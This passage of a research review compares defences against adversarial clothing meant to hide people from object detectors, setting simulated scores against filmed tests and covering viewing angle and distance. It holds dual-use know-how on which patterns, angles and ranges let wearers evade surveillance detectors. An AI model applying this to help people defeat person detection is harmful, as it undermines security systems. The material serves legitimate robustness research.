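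One weak point in the argument is its assumption, which doesn't always hold, that the simulated attack is at least as strong as the one a real attacker would use. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, which Li, Zhu and colleagues cite in support, pasting AdvTexture patches onto photographs left Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 41.9. On film, the printed shirts hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 93% of frames, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. The shirts covered more of the body than the pasted patches, and the two scores measure different things. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that printing strengthens an attack, but it does show that a simulation with too small a pattern can make a defence look better than it is.

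The argument also assumes that the defence works equally well on renderings and real frames. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) is a useful test of this. It marks areas with high entropy, where pixel values are unpredictable, then uses a neural network to complete the outline of the suspected patch and fills it in to match the surroundings. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average and corrects up to 94% of successful patch attacks.

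The next table gives results for nine defences against the outfit made for three detectors together.

| Defence | Method | Simulated AP50 | Filmed frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on small pixel changes | 11.08 | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Looks for high entropy and sharp contrasts | 0.76 | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame around the image | 1.65 | 81.25% |
| LGS | Suppresses areas with sharp contrasts | 1.19 | 82.81% |
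| Jedi | Fills in areas with high entropy | 17.24 | 87.50% |
| APE | Clips unusual signals in suspicious areas | 0.36 | 94.53% |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches with a trained network | 0.60 | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained detector | 0.60 | 96.09% |
| FNC | Caps strong signals inside the network | 3.71 | 98.44% |

Jedi had the highest simulated score but came fifth on film, where it missed 87.50% of frames. FNC fell from third in simulation to last on film. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.33, so the simulation did not reliably predict which defence would work best on film. But the order of the lower scores means little, because six of the nine defences scored below 2 in simulation.

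Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that Jedi's simulated score depended on the less realistic rendering. A real camera blurs fabric and adds noise to the background, so the clothing's entropy may stand out less than in a rendering. The scoring may also have contributed, because AP50 can count correct boxes with low confidence, while the filmed test ignored every box with confidence below 0.5.

Jedi's result shows that real capture can weaken a defence as well as an attack. It doesn't directly disprove the argument for simulated testing, since 17.24 is too poor a score for anyone to have called the defence successful. The weakening matters most for methods that first have to find the pattern, which adversarial training doesn't need to do. SAC and NAPGuard missed exactly as many frames as the undefended detector with all four outfits, which suggests that they never recognised the clothing as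 a patch.

In the 2026 film, Jedi scored 80.36 against AdvTexture and 92.85 against AdvCaT, although adaptive patterns had reduced it to 2.30 and 0.70 in simulation. In the 2025 film, it missed 78.91% of frames even with the outfit made for the undefended detector. Nobody had designed the filmed clothes to defeat Jedi, so adaptive attacks can't explain the difference. The patterns differed, and the actors in the AdvTexture film stood closer to the camera, where Jedi works better. A good result on film with one existing pattern can therefore be as misleading as a good result in simulation.

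New clothing designs also use more realistic simulations. *AdvTiles* (2026) optimises camouflage from small tiles, using Gaussian splatting to vary viewpoint, size, light and background. It reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. The pattern was also made into real clothing. Similar rendering could make simulated tests of defences more realistic.

### Angle and distance

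The clothes were least effective from the side. With the outfit made for three detectors, most defences missed the person in fewer frames at 90 degrees, probably because less of the pattern was visible. From the front, every defence missed the person in more than 80% of frames, including the adversarially trained detector, which missed 64.84% on average over all angles. It would therefore miss a person walking straight towards a camera more often than its average rate.

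AdvTexture reported a similar weakness at the sides. It found little difference between indoor and outdoor footage for shirts made to fool Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 91.2% indoors and 94.8% outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign poster lost more than half of its effect on Faster R-CNN outdoors, but they had optimised it for a different detector.

The printed clothes usually fooled detectors less often at greater distances. A shirt made to fool YOLOv2 succeeded 79.1% of the time at 1.6 m and 25.7% at 7 m, averaged over angles and confidence thresholds. In the 2025 film, most defences also missed the actors in fewer frames as the actors moved away, averaged over all angles. The exceptions were the adversarially trained detector and Jedi.

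Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the trained detector's problem to its weakness with small objects. On ordinary images, Li, Chen and Hu found that an adversarially trained detector had an average precision of 15.0 for small objects, 38% below a standard detector's 24.3. For large objects, it scored 40.7, which was 23% below the standard detector's 52.6.

The size of the test images may have made this worse. The PBCAT paper, which follows Li, Chen and Hu's training recipe, describes training images that are usually 800 pixels on the shorter side and at most 1,333 on the longer. Both filmed tests reduced each frame to 416 by 416 pixels. A widescreen frame would be 1,333 pixels wide in training but 416 in the test if the whole width is kept, so a person would appear less than a third as large. Touvron and colleagues found that classifiers lose accuracy when objects are smaller in testing than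 in training, and detectors may too.

The 2025 study does not report how often the trained detector missed people in ordinary clothes at each distance, so it is unknown how much the printed clothing increased misses at long range.
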